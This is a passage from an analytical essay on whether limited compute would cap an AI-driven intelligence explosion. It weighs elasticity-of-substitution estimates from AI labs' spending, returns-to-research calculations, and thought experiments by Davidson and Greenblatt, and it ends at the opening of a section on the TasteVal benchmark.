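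Both studies have considerable gaps. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their trend to about a million times the compute used in their experiments, and a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the difference. Neither study tested the later stages of training, in which models learn from feedback and practice, or the techniques that let models reason for longer before answering, although much of the recent progress in AI has come from these methods. Josephson expects the compute needs of these methods to differ substantially, because they often involve smaller models but many experiments.

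### Training, inference and data

Even unlimited experiments would not remove every shortage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in its September 2026 version, models AI progress as a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of each link in the loop is an elasticity, the percentage change in the link's output from a 1% change in its input. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities, and progress accelerates if φ plus this product is above 1.

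Too little training compute or data weakens the first link, from better algorithms to more capable AI, and too little compute for experiments or inference weakens the second, from more capable AI to faster discovery of algorithms. Suppose φ is 0.5, a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.8% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up the discovery of algorithms by 0.9%. The product of the two links is 0.72, adding φ gives 1.22, and progress accelerates. If the first link falls to 0.4, the total drops to 0.86 and progress slows, even though AI is just as good at research as before.

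Training compute matters most if algorithms work well only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing, because the lab has too little training compute to use the better algorithms, even if it has proof that they work.

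OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. With a fixed number of chips, compute used to run AI researchers has to be taken from experiments or other uses. Better software can ease this conflict by reducing the compute needed to run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that this creates an additional feedback loop, which can make progress accelerate when the main loop alone falls just short of doing so.

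They think the additional loop is currently weak. In a test by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run. By comparison, each further 1% of speed from human contributors cost about $2,500. The result suggests that the agents soon exhausted the easy improvements, and that cheaper inference would have helped them only a little. The test covered only mid-2026 systems and one well-studied task.

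The evidence on data is mixed. Some researchers attribute most algorithmic progress to better data, while others think better algorithms mainly let models learn more from the data they have, which would make a data shortage unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering the text used for initial training to give a one-time gain. They are more optimistic about the practice tasks that models learn from later, because AI systems could help design them. A lab would still need compute to generate those tasks and to train a model on them to find out whether they helped.

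## Estimates from AI labs' own spending and growth

AI labs have spent more than a decade deciding how many chips to buy and how many researchers to hire. Those decisions are more relevant to AI research than how factories behave, and since 2025 several people have used them to try to estimate how well labor can make up for missing compute.

### Thirteen years of uneven growth

In the comments below Davidson's Forethought note, Greenblatt argued that the history of AI contradicts the skeptics' formula. He estimated that compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. He estimated that labor in frontier AI research grew by three or perhaps four orders of magnitude, and by only about two after adjusting for the quality of recruits and the inefficiency of large teams.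 If the two inputs were strong complements, such uneven growth should have left labs with far more compute than their researchers could use, but labs kept buying more.

A substitution parameter of ρ = −0.4 fits AI labs' actual spending very poorly. Suppose compute and labor had equal weight in 2012, and compute then grew 10,000 times as much as labor. At this ρ, compute's weight would have fallen to about 2.5%. Doubling a lab's compute today would speed up its research by less than 2%, and a sensible lab would spend almost its whole research budget on people.

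If the weights on compute and labor are instead equal today, compute's weight in 2012 was above 97%, and hiring more researchers then would have achieved almost nothing. Greenblatt thought this might be the only consistent way to keep the formula, but doubted it was true. Another participant suggested that better tools had made each researcher more effective, so that effective labor kept up with compute. For that to happen, the tools would have had to make researchers about 10,000 times as effective.

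Whitfill replied that Greenblatt had left out prices. The change in compute per researcher means little unless it is compared with the change in prices. Compute became much cheaper over the period while wages rose, so labs would have used more compute per researcher even if the inputs were complements. With an elasticity of 0.7, for example, if the price of compute fell a thousandfold relative to wages, a lab would use about 126 times as much compute per researcher.

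But Greenblatt had also made a version of the argument that accounted for prices. In the same example, the lab uses 126 times as much compute per researcher at a thousandth of the relative price, so its spending on compute relative to wages falls to about an eighth of what it was. With any elasticity below 1, labs should spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper. Greenblatt thought this clearly had not happened.

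### Four labs and two answers

Whitfill and Wu tested this with data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They assume that each lab chooses the cheapest combination of compute and staff for the amount of research it wants to do. With a CES formula, that leads to a simple relationship:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and p is the price of compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and labs respond by using 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ by fitting a line to the data, with a separate constant for each lab to account for lasting differences in productivity. They assume that AI systems contributed no research labor before 2025.

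The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. That makes 25 yearly observations, although the results list 27. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu calculate each lab's training compute by adding up Epoch AI's estimates for its notable models, and they repeat the previous year's figure if the lab released no major model. Wage costs come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and from job postings, salary websites and news reports for other years and labs. They price compute at the cost of renting the chips that each lab was probably using.

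The estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and raw compute is 2.58, which would mean that labor replaces compute so easily that research has no maximum speed. With near-frontier experiments as the input instead of raw compute, the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, at which extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

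Both answers come from the same spending pattern, in which labs devoted a growing share of their research budgets to compute. Raw compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, and when buyers spend a larger share on something as its price falls, they are usually substituting it for something else. But frontier models grew so quickly that an experiment at 1% of frontier size became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation cost less. Spending a larger share on something despite a rising price usually means there is no good substitute for it, which suggests that compute and labor are complements. One commenter on the online version noted that research compute per employee had not risen much since 2018, which made the evidence for complements weaker than the commenter had expected.

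Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods. The table gives their estimates of σ, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Sample or method | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
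| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

Whitfill and Wu use an instrument because hidden factors could affect both relative wages and the use of compute. For example, if researchers get better at using compute, labs might both pay them more and buy more chips, which would look like labs replacing expensive labor with compute. The instrument keeps only the part of the wage variation that follows general pay for skilled workers in each lab's area.

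Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but this is true only of the near-frontier column. In the raw-compute column, the last estimate is below 1, and the estimate from 2020 onward is too imprecise to rule out a value below 1. The standard errors are also less reliable than they look. When Whitfill and Wu simulate errors in their data, the standard errors of the main estimates rise to 0.66 and 0.42. They calculate the ordinary standard errors by treating observations from the same lab as related, a method that works poorly with only four labs. Wages, chip prices, headcounts and training runs also mostly followed steady trends, so the 27 observations contain much less information than 27 independent ones would.

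### Research compute as a third of training compute

Labs do not publish how much compute they use for experiments. Whitfill and Wu set it at one-third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a report in *The Information* about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They call this the coarsest of their variables. The fixed ratio also means that each lab could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, and they acknowledge in a footnote that their near-frontier estimate could therefore be "badly wrong".

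The equation for the near-frontier model shows why. It includes training compute, T, as an additional explanation for how much compute labs use per employee:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

But K is T/3, so the left side equals ln T − ln H − ln 3. Training compute is therefore on both sides, and the term on the right fully accounts for the one on the left. That leaves only headcount for relative prices to explain. If headcount had no relationship with relative prices once training compute was taken into account, the regression would give a σ of exactly 0, the value for perfect complements. An estimate of −0.10 means only that, for a given amount of training compute, labs had about 0.1% more employees when wages were 1% higher relative to the price of compute. Having training compute on both sides also helps explain why the model accounts for 98% of the variation.

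The near-frontier result therefore comes mostly from the assumption about research compute, but that does not make the opposite conclusion correct. If the number of experiments was constant, a more informative test would compare headcount with the cost of an experiment. If that cost rose tenfold relative to wages, a lab with an elasticity of 1 would have hired ten times as many people for the same number of experiments, and a lab with an elasticity of 0.5 about three times as many. The model includes this comparison if its two coefficients must sum to 1, but Whitfill and Wu estimate them separately and use only the one on prices.

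In the online version, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the near-frontier model if they had to pick one, because adding training compute to the raw-compute model should not change the estimate of σ if that model were correct. This reasoning fails when research compute is a fixed fraction of training compute, because training compute then makes up most of the left side of the equation, and adding it will change the estimate whichever model is correct. They had already warned in a footnote that the argument was far from conclusive, and the paper says only that it is not obvious which model is right.

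The raw-compute estimate uses the same fraction. It measures how training compute per employee changed with prices, so it is correct only if research compute kept pace with training compute.

### Spending that the data miss

A reader of the online version compared Whitfill and Wu's figures with OpenAI's accounts. Their method implies that OpenAI's research in 2023 and 2024 used about 1.3×10^25 operations, which would cost around $30 million, but OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone.

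Whitfill and Wu answered that this kind of error need not affect σ. If the true amount of research compute is always, say, 30 times their figure, the factor of 30 only changes the constant in the equation. The estimate is biased only if the factor varies with relative prices. They conceded that people should be less certain about the results, because much about how labs count their compute is unclear.

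The factor probably did change between 2014 and 2024, as labs went from publishing most of their models to keeping many secret, and from small research groups to companies with large products. The reader also pointed out that OpenAI's reported $3 billion of training compute in 2024 would pay for about 50 models the size of GPT-4, so much of that "training" may have been experiments. If so, one-third is too low a ratio even for the company and year it came from. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which suggests a ratio of nine to one.

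Another commenter questioned whether labs minimize their costs in the way the model requires. The commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would make progress 1.5 times as fast, while doubling its chips would make it only 1.18 times as fast. If so, a cost-minimizing lab should spend about two and a half times as much on researchers as on research compute. The commenter thought Anthropic spent only about 0.28 times as much on researchers as on research compute, which is about a ninefold discrepancy. Whitfill and Wu had a better figure for OpenAI, which spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. That reduces the discrepancy to less than fourfold, if the guesses about progress are right.

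Several things could explain such a gap. Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic came with a computing partnership, so Anthropic may not have paid market prices for its chips. Labs pay employees largely in shares, whose value has risen enormously. A fast-growing lab may be unable to train and manage new people quickly enough, whatever it pays them. Labs also buy chips to serve customers or to use later for automated research. Whitfill and Wu agreed that costs like these could bias their estimate, especially if they changed over time. They also suggested that σ might fall as labor becomes more abundant, in which case an explosion would begin and then stop once σ dropped below 1.

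### Counting better software

The last row of the table probably comes from another exchange in the same discussion. If better algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips, as Davidson argues, the price of an experiment fell faster than the price of chips. Whitfill and Wu accepted that their estimate had ignored this. When they adjusted the price of compute for it, assuming that software efficiency doubled every eight months, they got a σ of 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10. The paper reports 0.893 for a version with different compute prices, which is almost certainly the same calculation.

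This value is close to Davidson's view of AI research and corresponds to a ρ of −0.12. The maximum speed is then about 325 times today's pace with equal weights, or about 28 times with a weight of two-thirds on compute. The estimate is only one standard error below 1, so it does not rule out Cobb-Douglas.

However, the adjustment appears to be incomplete. If software efficiency, A, makes each chip more productive, it lowers the price of effective compute but also increases the amount a lab has. The correct equation is

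ln(AK/H) = σ × ln(Aw/p) + constant

The version that Whitfill and Wu posted adjusts the price of compute for software efficiency but not the quantity of compute per employee (K/H). Assuming steady growth rates, the estimates of 2.58 and 0.89 are consistent with compute per employee growing about fourfold a year and wages rising about 1.7-fold a year relative to the price of compute. Including software efficiency in both raises these rates to about 12-fold and fivefold. By this rough calculation, a complete adjustment would bring the elasticity back above 1, to about 1.5.

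In this version of the model, however, σ does not affect the long-run condition for an explosion if AI researchers and experiments get cheaper at the same rate.

### From growth rates to returns

Later in 2025, Ho and Whitfill used data on labs to estimate a different quantity, the returns to research (r). They reasoned that if software has improved at a steady rate, research effort must have grown just fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. In that case, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort:

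r = g_A / [s × g_K + (1 − s) × g_L]

Here g_A, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of software efficiency, compute and labor, and s is the weight on compute. Ho and Whitfill estimated input growth from OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Their continuous growth rates were 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for labor, or about 3.7-fold and 2.3-fold a year. For software efficiency they used 1.1, a tripling every year. They set s to 0.67, compute's share of research spending. The low end of their range for that share, 0.59, follows from OpenAI's spending of $1 billion on compute and $700 million on labor.

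Research effort therefore grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15, and r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. That is slightly too low for progress to accelerate, even if compute could grow along with labor. With compute fixed, only labor can grow, and its one-third weight in a Cobb-Douglas formula lowers the effective returns to about 0.32. In Eth and Davidson's simple model, each doubling of software efficiency would then take more than four times as long as the one before.

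Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from the number of published papers in three fields and got higher central estimates, from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% interval ran from 1.07 to 3.21. Dividing by three lowers all the central estimates below 1 and the top of that interval to 1.07.

They have limited confidence in both approaches. Research in one field often helps another. For example, the residual connections in language models owe much to work on computer vision. OpenAI also benefits from academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than at the labs. Including academia in the calculation would lower the growth rate of research effort and raise r. For output, they had only an average growth rate for software and had to assume it was constant, although models that reason at length before answering may have sped it up.

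### How much compute counts

The effective returns depend heavily on the weight of compute, which can also be estimated from sources other than a lab's budget. In an online estimate, Greenblatt combined guesses with answers to informal poll questions and concluded that researchers with a tenth of their present compute would work about 2.5 times slower once they had adapted. Under Cobb-Douglas, that implies a weight of log₁₀(2.5), or about 0.4.

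With this weight, Ho and Whitfill's growth rates give an r of 1.07 and effective returns of 0.64 with fixed compute. These returns are twice what Ho and Whitfill found but still below the 1 needed for an explosion. With the same growth rates, the returns would reach 1 only if the weight were below about 0.16.

Faster software progress would make a bigger difference. In February 2026, Epoch estimated a rate of about tenfold a year, instead of threefold, with a very wide range. The table shows the effective returns at each rate when compute is held fixed. An explosion requires a value above 1.

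| Weight on compute | Software improves 3-fold a year | Software improves 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.34 |

The data therefore do not rule out an explosion under Cobb-Douglas, but only with both the faster rate and the lower weight. Greenblatt's own inputs gave a result close to the threshold. Greenblatt used a weight of 0.4, with software improving 3.5-fold a year, hardware growing fourfold, and labor growing only 1.6-fold after adjustments for quality and duplicated work. Greenblatt first combined these incorrectly, then accepted another participant's corrected calculation, which gave 0.9. With software improving fourfold, the result was 0.99. Most of the difference from 0.64 comes from the slower growth of labor, which implies that less research effort produced the same software progress.

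If better software lets the number of experiments keep growing on fixed chips, there is no reason to cut the returns to a third. But better software must have had the same effect in the past, so research effort grew faster than Ho and Whitfill assumed. With a weight of 0.67, this correction lowers r from 0.96 to 0.58, which is above the 0.32 obtained by cutting the returns to a third but still below 1. Under Cobb-Douglas, the two methods always agree about whether progress accelerates, because they describe the same history in different terms. Davidson's argument that experiments can use less compute therefore matters if compute and labor are complements, but it does not turn a slowdown into an explosion in the Cobb-Douglas case.

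If ρ is −0.4, as the skeptics assume, losing 90% of one's compute is much more damaging than under Cobb-Douglas. For researchers to slow down by a factor of only 2.5, as in the poll, compute's weight today would have to be about 0.29. The maximum speed would then be about 22 times today's pace, instead of 6 times with equal weights.

The commenter's guesses about doubling Anthropic's chips and researchers also imply a relative weight of about 0.3 for compute. Estimates based on people's judgments about research thus range from 0.3 to 0.4, while those based on labs' budgets range from 0.59 to 0.75. Budgets reflect real decisions, but compute's share of spending overstates its weight if labs cannot hire as many good researchers as they want at current salaries, because an extra researcher is then worth more than the salary suggests. The judgments may be unreliable because few researchers have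 recently tried working with a tenth of their compute, and they may not know how much it would slow them down.

### Eth and Davidson's higher figure

Eth and Davidson reached a more favorable result in their Forethought report. They started from Epoch's estimate of r for computer vision, 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson also roughly estimated r at 4 for algorithms in general, by comparing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates.

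These figures mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and they measure efficiency rather than new abilities. Eth and Davidson thought each omission might justify as much as doubling r, and estimated r at about 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for a lab with fixed hardware. In that case, r would be near the bottom of the range if progress requires large experiments, and near the top if better prompting and scaffolding can achieve a lot.

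Davidson had posted a more detailed version of this reasoning before the report came out:

1. Start with 1.4 for computer vision.
2. Double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes models more capable.
3. Raise it to about 4 for improvements made after the initial training.
4. Lower it to 3, because compute for experiments would stop growing.
5. Lower it to 1.7, because researchers could no longer look for easy discoveries at new scales of hardware.
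6. Lower it to 1.2, because returns should diminish as software approaches its physical limits.

In the fifth step, Davidson multiplied r by 9/16, the ratio of the doubling times found in two studies of image recognition. Epoch found that efficiency doubled every nine months, while OpenAI, which looked only at the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, found that it doubled every 16 months.

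The fourth and fifth steps together reduce r by a factor of about 2.4, close to the factor of three that Ho and Whitfill used. The two sides therefore largely agree about how much a fixed supply of chips would reduce the returns to research. Most of their disagreement is about the second and third steps, which raise r from 1.4 to 4 before compute enters the calculation. The evidence for those steps is thin. For the second, Davidson averaged two estimates, about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity, and gave the experiments more weight. Ho and Whitfill agree that models based on the number of researchers neglect gains in intelligence, but they aren't sure which way that biases the result. Smarter researchers might be worth far more than additional ones, or intelligence might be growing much more slowly than efficiency.

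### The evidence as of late 2026

Eth and Davidson also co-wrote, with 20 others, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the September 2026 paper that calls the evidence on compute mixed. For its main projection, the paper leaves compute out and averages Ho and Whitfill's estimates from published papers. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the last, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half. Adding a weight of 0.67 on compute to the same calculation makes each doubling take about 46% longer than the last. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.4, each takes about 12% longer.

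The paper's supplement gives several reasons why estimates of r may be wrong. Rapid growth in compute may have inflated them, as Eth and Davidson had conceded, while leaving out progress after initial training may have made them too low. Existing estimates also measure training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on how efficiently it runs its models. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both.

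The paper cites Whitfill and Wu for its statement that an explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Their model supports that conclusion if near-frontier experiments and labor are complements. But the evidence that they are complements is the estimate of −0.10, which depends on assuming that research compute is always a third of training compute. The "limited available data" the paper mentions are therefore even more limited than its wording suggests.

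Whitfill has since worked on a broader model with Cunningham and seven others. In a short METR note describing the model, *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the model. They write that labs had released a lot of useful data in the preceding six months but could release much more.

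### Experiments that could narrow the range

One experiment Ho and Whitfill proposed would test how much software progress comes from better training data, since historical studies cannot separate data from algorithms. They also suggested scaling experiments to find out how often ideas that work in small training runs work in large ones. Their proposal that most directly addresses the compute dispute is to assign compute budgets to researchers at random. The labs with the most compute also tend to have the best researchers and the largest models. This problem affects all the historical estimates, and random assignment would solve it.

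An experiment that varied only compute would measure compute's weight at today's mix of inputs. To measure the elasticity of substitution, it would also have to vary labor. If compute and labor have equal weights, doubling an ordinary team's compute should speed it up by 41% under Cobb-Douglas and 38% at ρ = −0.4, a difference that is almost impossible to detect. For a team with ten times as much labor, the gain would still be 41% under Cobb-Douglas but about 61% at ρ = −0.4, which an experiment could detect. AI agents would make this experiment much cheaper, because a lab can run ten times as many agents without hiring anyone.

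Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the proposals have limits. Testing whether an idea works at the frontier requires a frontier-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford. A commenter also doubted that the experiments would produce much that ordinary machine-learning research does not already cover, and suggested studying which research tasks AI still cannot do.

Researchers have tried parts of this program. Josephson and colleagues tested several improvements on one small model before Ho and Whitfill wrote, and Gundlach and colleagues later measured how the value of algorithms changes with scale. Whitfill and Wu announced plans in August 2025 for randomized trials to measure the elasticity, but nobody appears to have published a trial with randomly assigned compute budgets. The September 2026 paper cites no such trial in its discussion of compute. It recommends that policymakers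 consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers.

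## Whether better and faster researchers would get past the cap

Davidson objects that factory data leave out smarter and faster workers. His objection also applies to the figures from AI labs. Whitfill and Wu count employees regardless of how good they are, but in a software intelligence explosion, each generation of AI researchers would be more capable than the last.

Whether better researchers raise the maximum speed depends on how their ability affects research. A brilliant researcher might count as many ordinary ones, which raises cognitive labor (L) in the CES formula but leaves the maximum speed the same, even for a superintelligence. But a better researcher might also learn more from each experiment, which has the same effect as having more chips. If ability doubles the value of every experiment, the maximum speed doubles too. If it doubles both inputs, research goes twice as fast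 at any elasticity, just as research speeds up when better software lets the same chips supply more of both inputs.

A commenter on the forum edition of the Forethought note similarly argued that more researchers can mainly run more experiments in parallel, with diminishing returns, while smarter researchers can raise the rate of progress itself because they choose better experiments and learn more from each.

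### A survey of eight researchers

Davidson's evidence that ability matters comes from a small survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. They asked eight AI researchers to compare a lab where everyone is as good as the median employee with one where everyone is as good as the best. The median guess was that the second lab would make progress six times as fast.

If that is right, the skeptics' figures are hard to defend. At ρ = −0.4, with equal weights on labor and compute, even unlimited labor makes progress only about six times as fast, so replacing median employees with the best ones would achieve the whole possible gain. For a sixfold gain, the best employee would have to be worth 36 median ones under Cobb-Douglas, and about 100 at ρ = −0.2. A simpler explanation is that the best researchers also use compute better. They would then need to be only six times as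 good as median researchers, both in their own work and in their use of compute.

But eight guesses are very weak evidence. No lab has ever had a staff made up entirely of people as good as its best researcher, so nobody could answer from experience. The best researchers in a lab probably also get more chips than their colleagues, so part of what looks like talent may be compute, and a lab full of such people could not give each of them a large share of the chips. The survey also covers only differences between human experts, and Davidson's argument needs the gains to continue well beyond that range.

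### How fast could software progress possibly be?

Davidson puts more weight on a different argument. Suppose a lab suddenly had trillions of superintelligent researchers but no new chips. In the Forethought note, Davidson finds it implausible that software would improve less than ten times as fast as today, and somewhat implausible that it would improve less than 30 times as fast. With equal weights, these speeds correspond to ρ of about −0.3 and −0.2, so Davidson prefers a range of −0.2 to 0.

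The intuition rests on particular things that a lab could do with abundant labor:

- It could run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them.
- It could watch every experiment and stop it as soon as the result was clear.
- It could design experiments that reveal more, and come up with much better ideas to test.
- It could optimize every part of the software stack, so that the same experiment needs less time on a chip.

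Several moderate savings in compute could combine into a large one. If smaller experiments saved a factor of three, early stopping a factor of two and faster code a factor of 1.7, the same chips could do about ten times as much research, even without better ideas. These numbers are illustrative, and real savings overlap, since a lab that has already shrunk its experiments has less to gain from stopping them early. Gundlach and colleagues found such overlap among improvements to the transformer, which saved much less together than their separate effects implied.

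The ρ implied by a given maximum speed also depends on the weight of compute. With a weight of two-thirds, a maximum speed of 10 implies a ρ of about −0.18, and a maximum of 30 implies about −0.12. Someone who shares Davidson's intuition about speed but accepts Ho and Whitfill's spending figures must therefore believe that labor and compute are even easier to substitute than Davidson does.

Davidson notes that a skeptic could "simply bite the bullet" and argue that the maximum speed really is low. That position is coherent. Researchers at frontier labs already compete for chips, so they have strong reasons not to waste them, and some questions may need a certain amount of computation however clever the researcher is. A skeptic who argues this no longer needs data from factories, but does need to show that the savings on Davidson's list are small. Davidson formed the opposite view by thinking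 through the list and talking to AI researchers, so in 2025 neither side had measurements to support its view.

### One slow researcher and an abacus

In the comments on the Forethought note, Greenblatt gave another argument against the low maximum. He imagined a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as capable as a median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. An economist in that world could apply the same formula and conclude that billions of superintelligences would make progress only a few times faster. That would be absurd, because today's labs already progress far more than a few times faster than Bob could.

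The second thought experiment reverses the inputs. The labs have their present staff, but their only computer is a person with an abacus. The same reasoning would then imply that giving them a modern chip, which performs 10^15 operations a second, could make progress only a few times faster.

Greenblatt concluded that the low ceiling depends on an unstated assumption. The formula gives a maximum of 6 at ρ = −0.4 only if labor and compute matter equally today. Compute has grown much faster than labor, so Greenblatt thought it would be an "astonishing coincidence" if the two were in balance now.

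Davidson replied that the assumption was deliberate and that neither imaginary world satisfies it. Bob could not use the chips he already has, so nobody in his world would pay for more. In the abacus world, another researcher would be worth almost nothing. Real labs pay high salaries and ask for more compute, which shows that they want more of both. Another commenter objected that salaries were not that high, and that labs hire famous researchers partly to impress investors. Someone later commented that pay had since risen to within a factor of ten of spending on compute, at least at Meta.

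The formula supports Davidson's reply. The table shows what it predicts for different amounts of effective labor with today's chips, starting from equal weights.

| Effective labor (today = 1) | Speed at ρ = −0.4 | Compute's weight at ρ = −0.4 | Speed under Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
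| 10 | 2.4 | 0.72 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 0.86 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 0.94 | 32 |

If a lab has 1,000 researchers, Bob supplies a ten-thousandth of its labor. At ρ = −0.4, his progress would be about 1,900 times slower than the lab's, and unlimited labor could speed it up by a factor of more than 10,000. An economist in Bob's world who assumed equal weights would be using the wrong weights.

A rough balance today need not be a coincidence either, because labs can shift spending toward whichever input is scarcer. Greenblatt's argument from the history of that spending is harder to reconcile with the formula than the example of Bob is.

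### A lab of slow aliens

Greenblatt's third example, which is closer to the present, is a company with all of OpenAI's resources but staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly than humans. Its best researcher is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt guessed that this company would progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. By symmetry, a company whose employees were all as good as the best human researchers and thought ten times faster should progress perhaps ten times faster than OpenAI, or more. It would be surprising if the benefits of better researchers stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's staff.

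The symmetry holds under Cobb-Douglas but not at ρ = −0.4. At that value, the aliens would be ten times slower than OpenAI if they supplied about a thirty-second of its effective labor, but a company with 32 times OpenAI's effective labor would progress only a little over three times as fast. The returns are already falling at the human level, though they do not stop suddenly there. A skeptic can therefore agree with Greenblatt about the aliens and still expect much less from superhuman researchers.

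Davidson's first answer used the version of the formula in which near-frontier experiments replace raw compute. The aliens would not have time to write the code for all the experiments their chips could run, so they would not ask for more chips. Human researchers do ask for more, which shows that we are not in the aliens' situation. It might be a "weird empirical coincidence" that labor helps a great deal up to our level and much less beyond it, but the demand for chips is evidence that this is the case.

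Davidson then partly retracted this. More chips would probably still help the aliens, who could use a program to search through many network designs or run every experiment at a large scale. Evolution produced intelligence through an enormous number of trials, with almost no thinking behind it. Davidson called the alien company probably the best argument against the near-frontier version, though not a devastating one, because its defenders could insist that extra compute would be useless to the aliens.

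They may not have to go that far. When the aliens are ten times slower than OpenAI at ρ = −0.4, compute still has a weight of about 0.2, so doubling their chips would speed them up by roughly a tenth. Whether this seems too little is a matter of intuition. The example is mainly useful for showing that anyone who believes in a low maximum must think today's researchers are already near the point where ability stops helping much.

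### A cap on labor alone

Greenblatt also tried to build a better model for the skeptics. In it, more compute always speeds up progress, and labor multiplies the result, but only up to a limit that hardly depends on how much compute the lab has. This could happen if a lab with more chips mainly runs bigger experiments, which need no more people than small ones, and if better design can improve an experiment only by a limited amount.

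The CES formula is symmetric in compute and labor, so it limits what more compute can achieve without more labor, as well as the reverse. The asymmetric model removes the limit on compute but keeps the one on labor. It can therefore explain why labs kept increasing their chip purchases much faster than their hiring, which is hard to explain with the symmetric formula, and it still implies that a billion AI researchers wouldn't help much.

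In the asymmetric model, the useful amount of labor stays roughly fixed as compute grows, whereas in the CES formula a lab with ten times the compute can also use ten times the labor. Under the asymmetric model, a lab that expands both inputs together will therefore eventually gain nothing from more researchers. Greenblatt considered the model somewhat plausible but called this prediction "somewhat crazy". Davidson found it less strange because labs' largest training runs grow as the labs do, and they may learn nothing from an experiment a billionth of that size. Even so, both doubted that any such limit would apply before progress was ten times as fast as today.

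### Experiments that have to wait for one another

Davidson raised a separate obstacle that has little to do with the number of chips. Researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next. Suppose a discovery takes ten week-long experiments in a row, with two days of thinking after each. The project takes 90 days. Infinitely fast thinkers would finish in 70, and more chips would not shorten that if each experiment still took a week.

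A lab can ease this limit by running fewer experiments at once and putting more chips on each. Doubling the chips on an experiment may cut its running time by about half, until the work becomes too hard to divide among more chips. More efficient algorithms also shorten experiments. Greenblatt pointed out that faster computers make faster thinking more valuable. If a computer could finish any experiment within a nanosecond, researchers would have to plan the next one within a nanosecond to make full use of it.

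Davidson sketched a formula in which a serial limit produces steeply diminishing returns:

progress per week = log(1000 + L^0.5 × E^0.5)

Here L is labor and E is the number of experiments. As written, the formula implies a good deal of progress even with no researchers, so only its shape is informative. Subtracting that starting amount leaves a curve that is nearly straight while research effort is well below 1,000 and then flattens. If today's effort is 1,000, a thousandfold increase makes progress ten times as fast, but it would take a million times as much labor if the number of experiments stayed fixed.

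Davidson did not believe the formula. Applied to other sciences, it would mean that expanding research eventually becomes pointless, which Davidson thought had never happened. It also underestimates how much researchers could improve and speed up experiments. And its constant needs just the right value for labor to matter a lot in going from the slow aliens to OpenAI but very little in going from OpenAI to superintelligence. Davidson still expected experiments that must be run in sequence to slow progress somewhat, and noted that Greenblatt's main argument about the growth of compute does not address this limit.

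### TasteVal: judgment tested on a fixed budget

In 2025, estimates of the value of better researchers relied on guesses and thought experiments about hypothetical companies. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of this value in *TasteVal*. They define "research taste" as the ability to pick good problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and they tested the last two.

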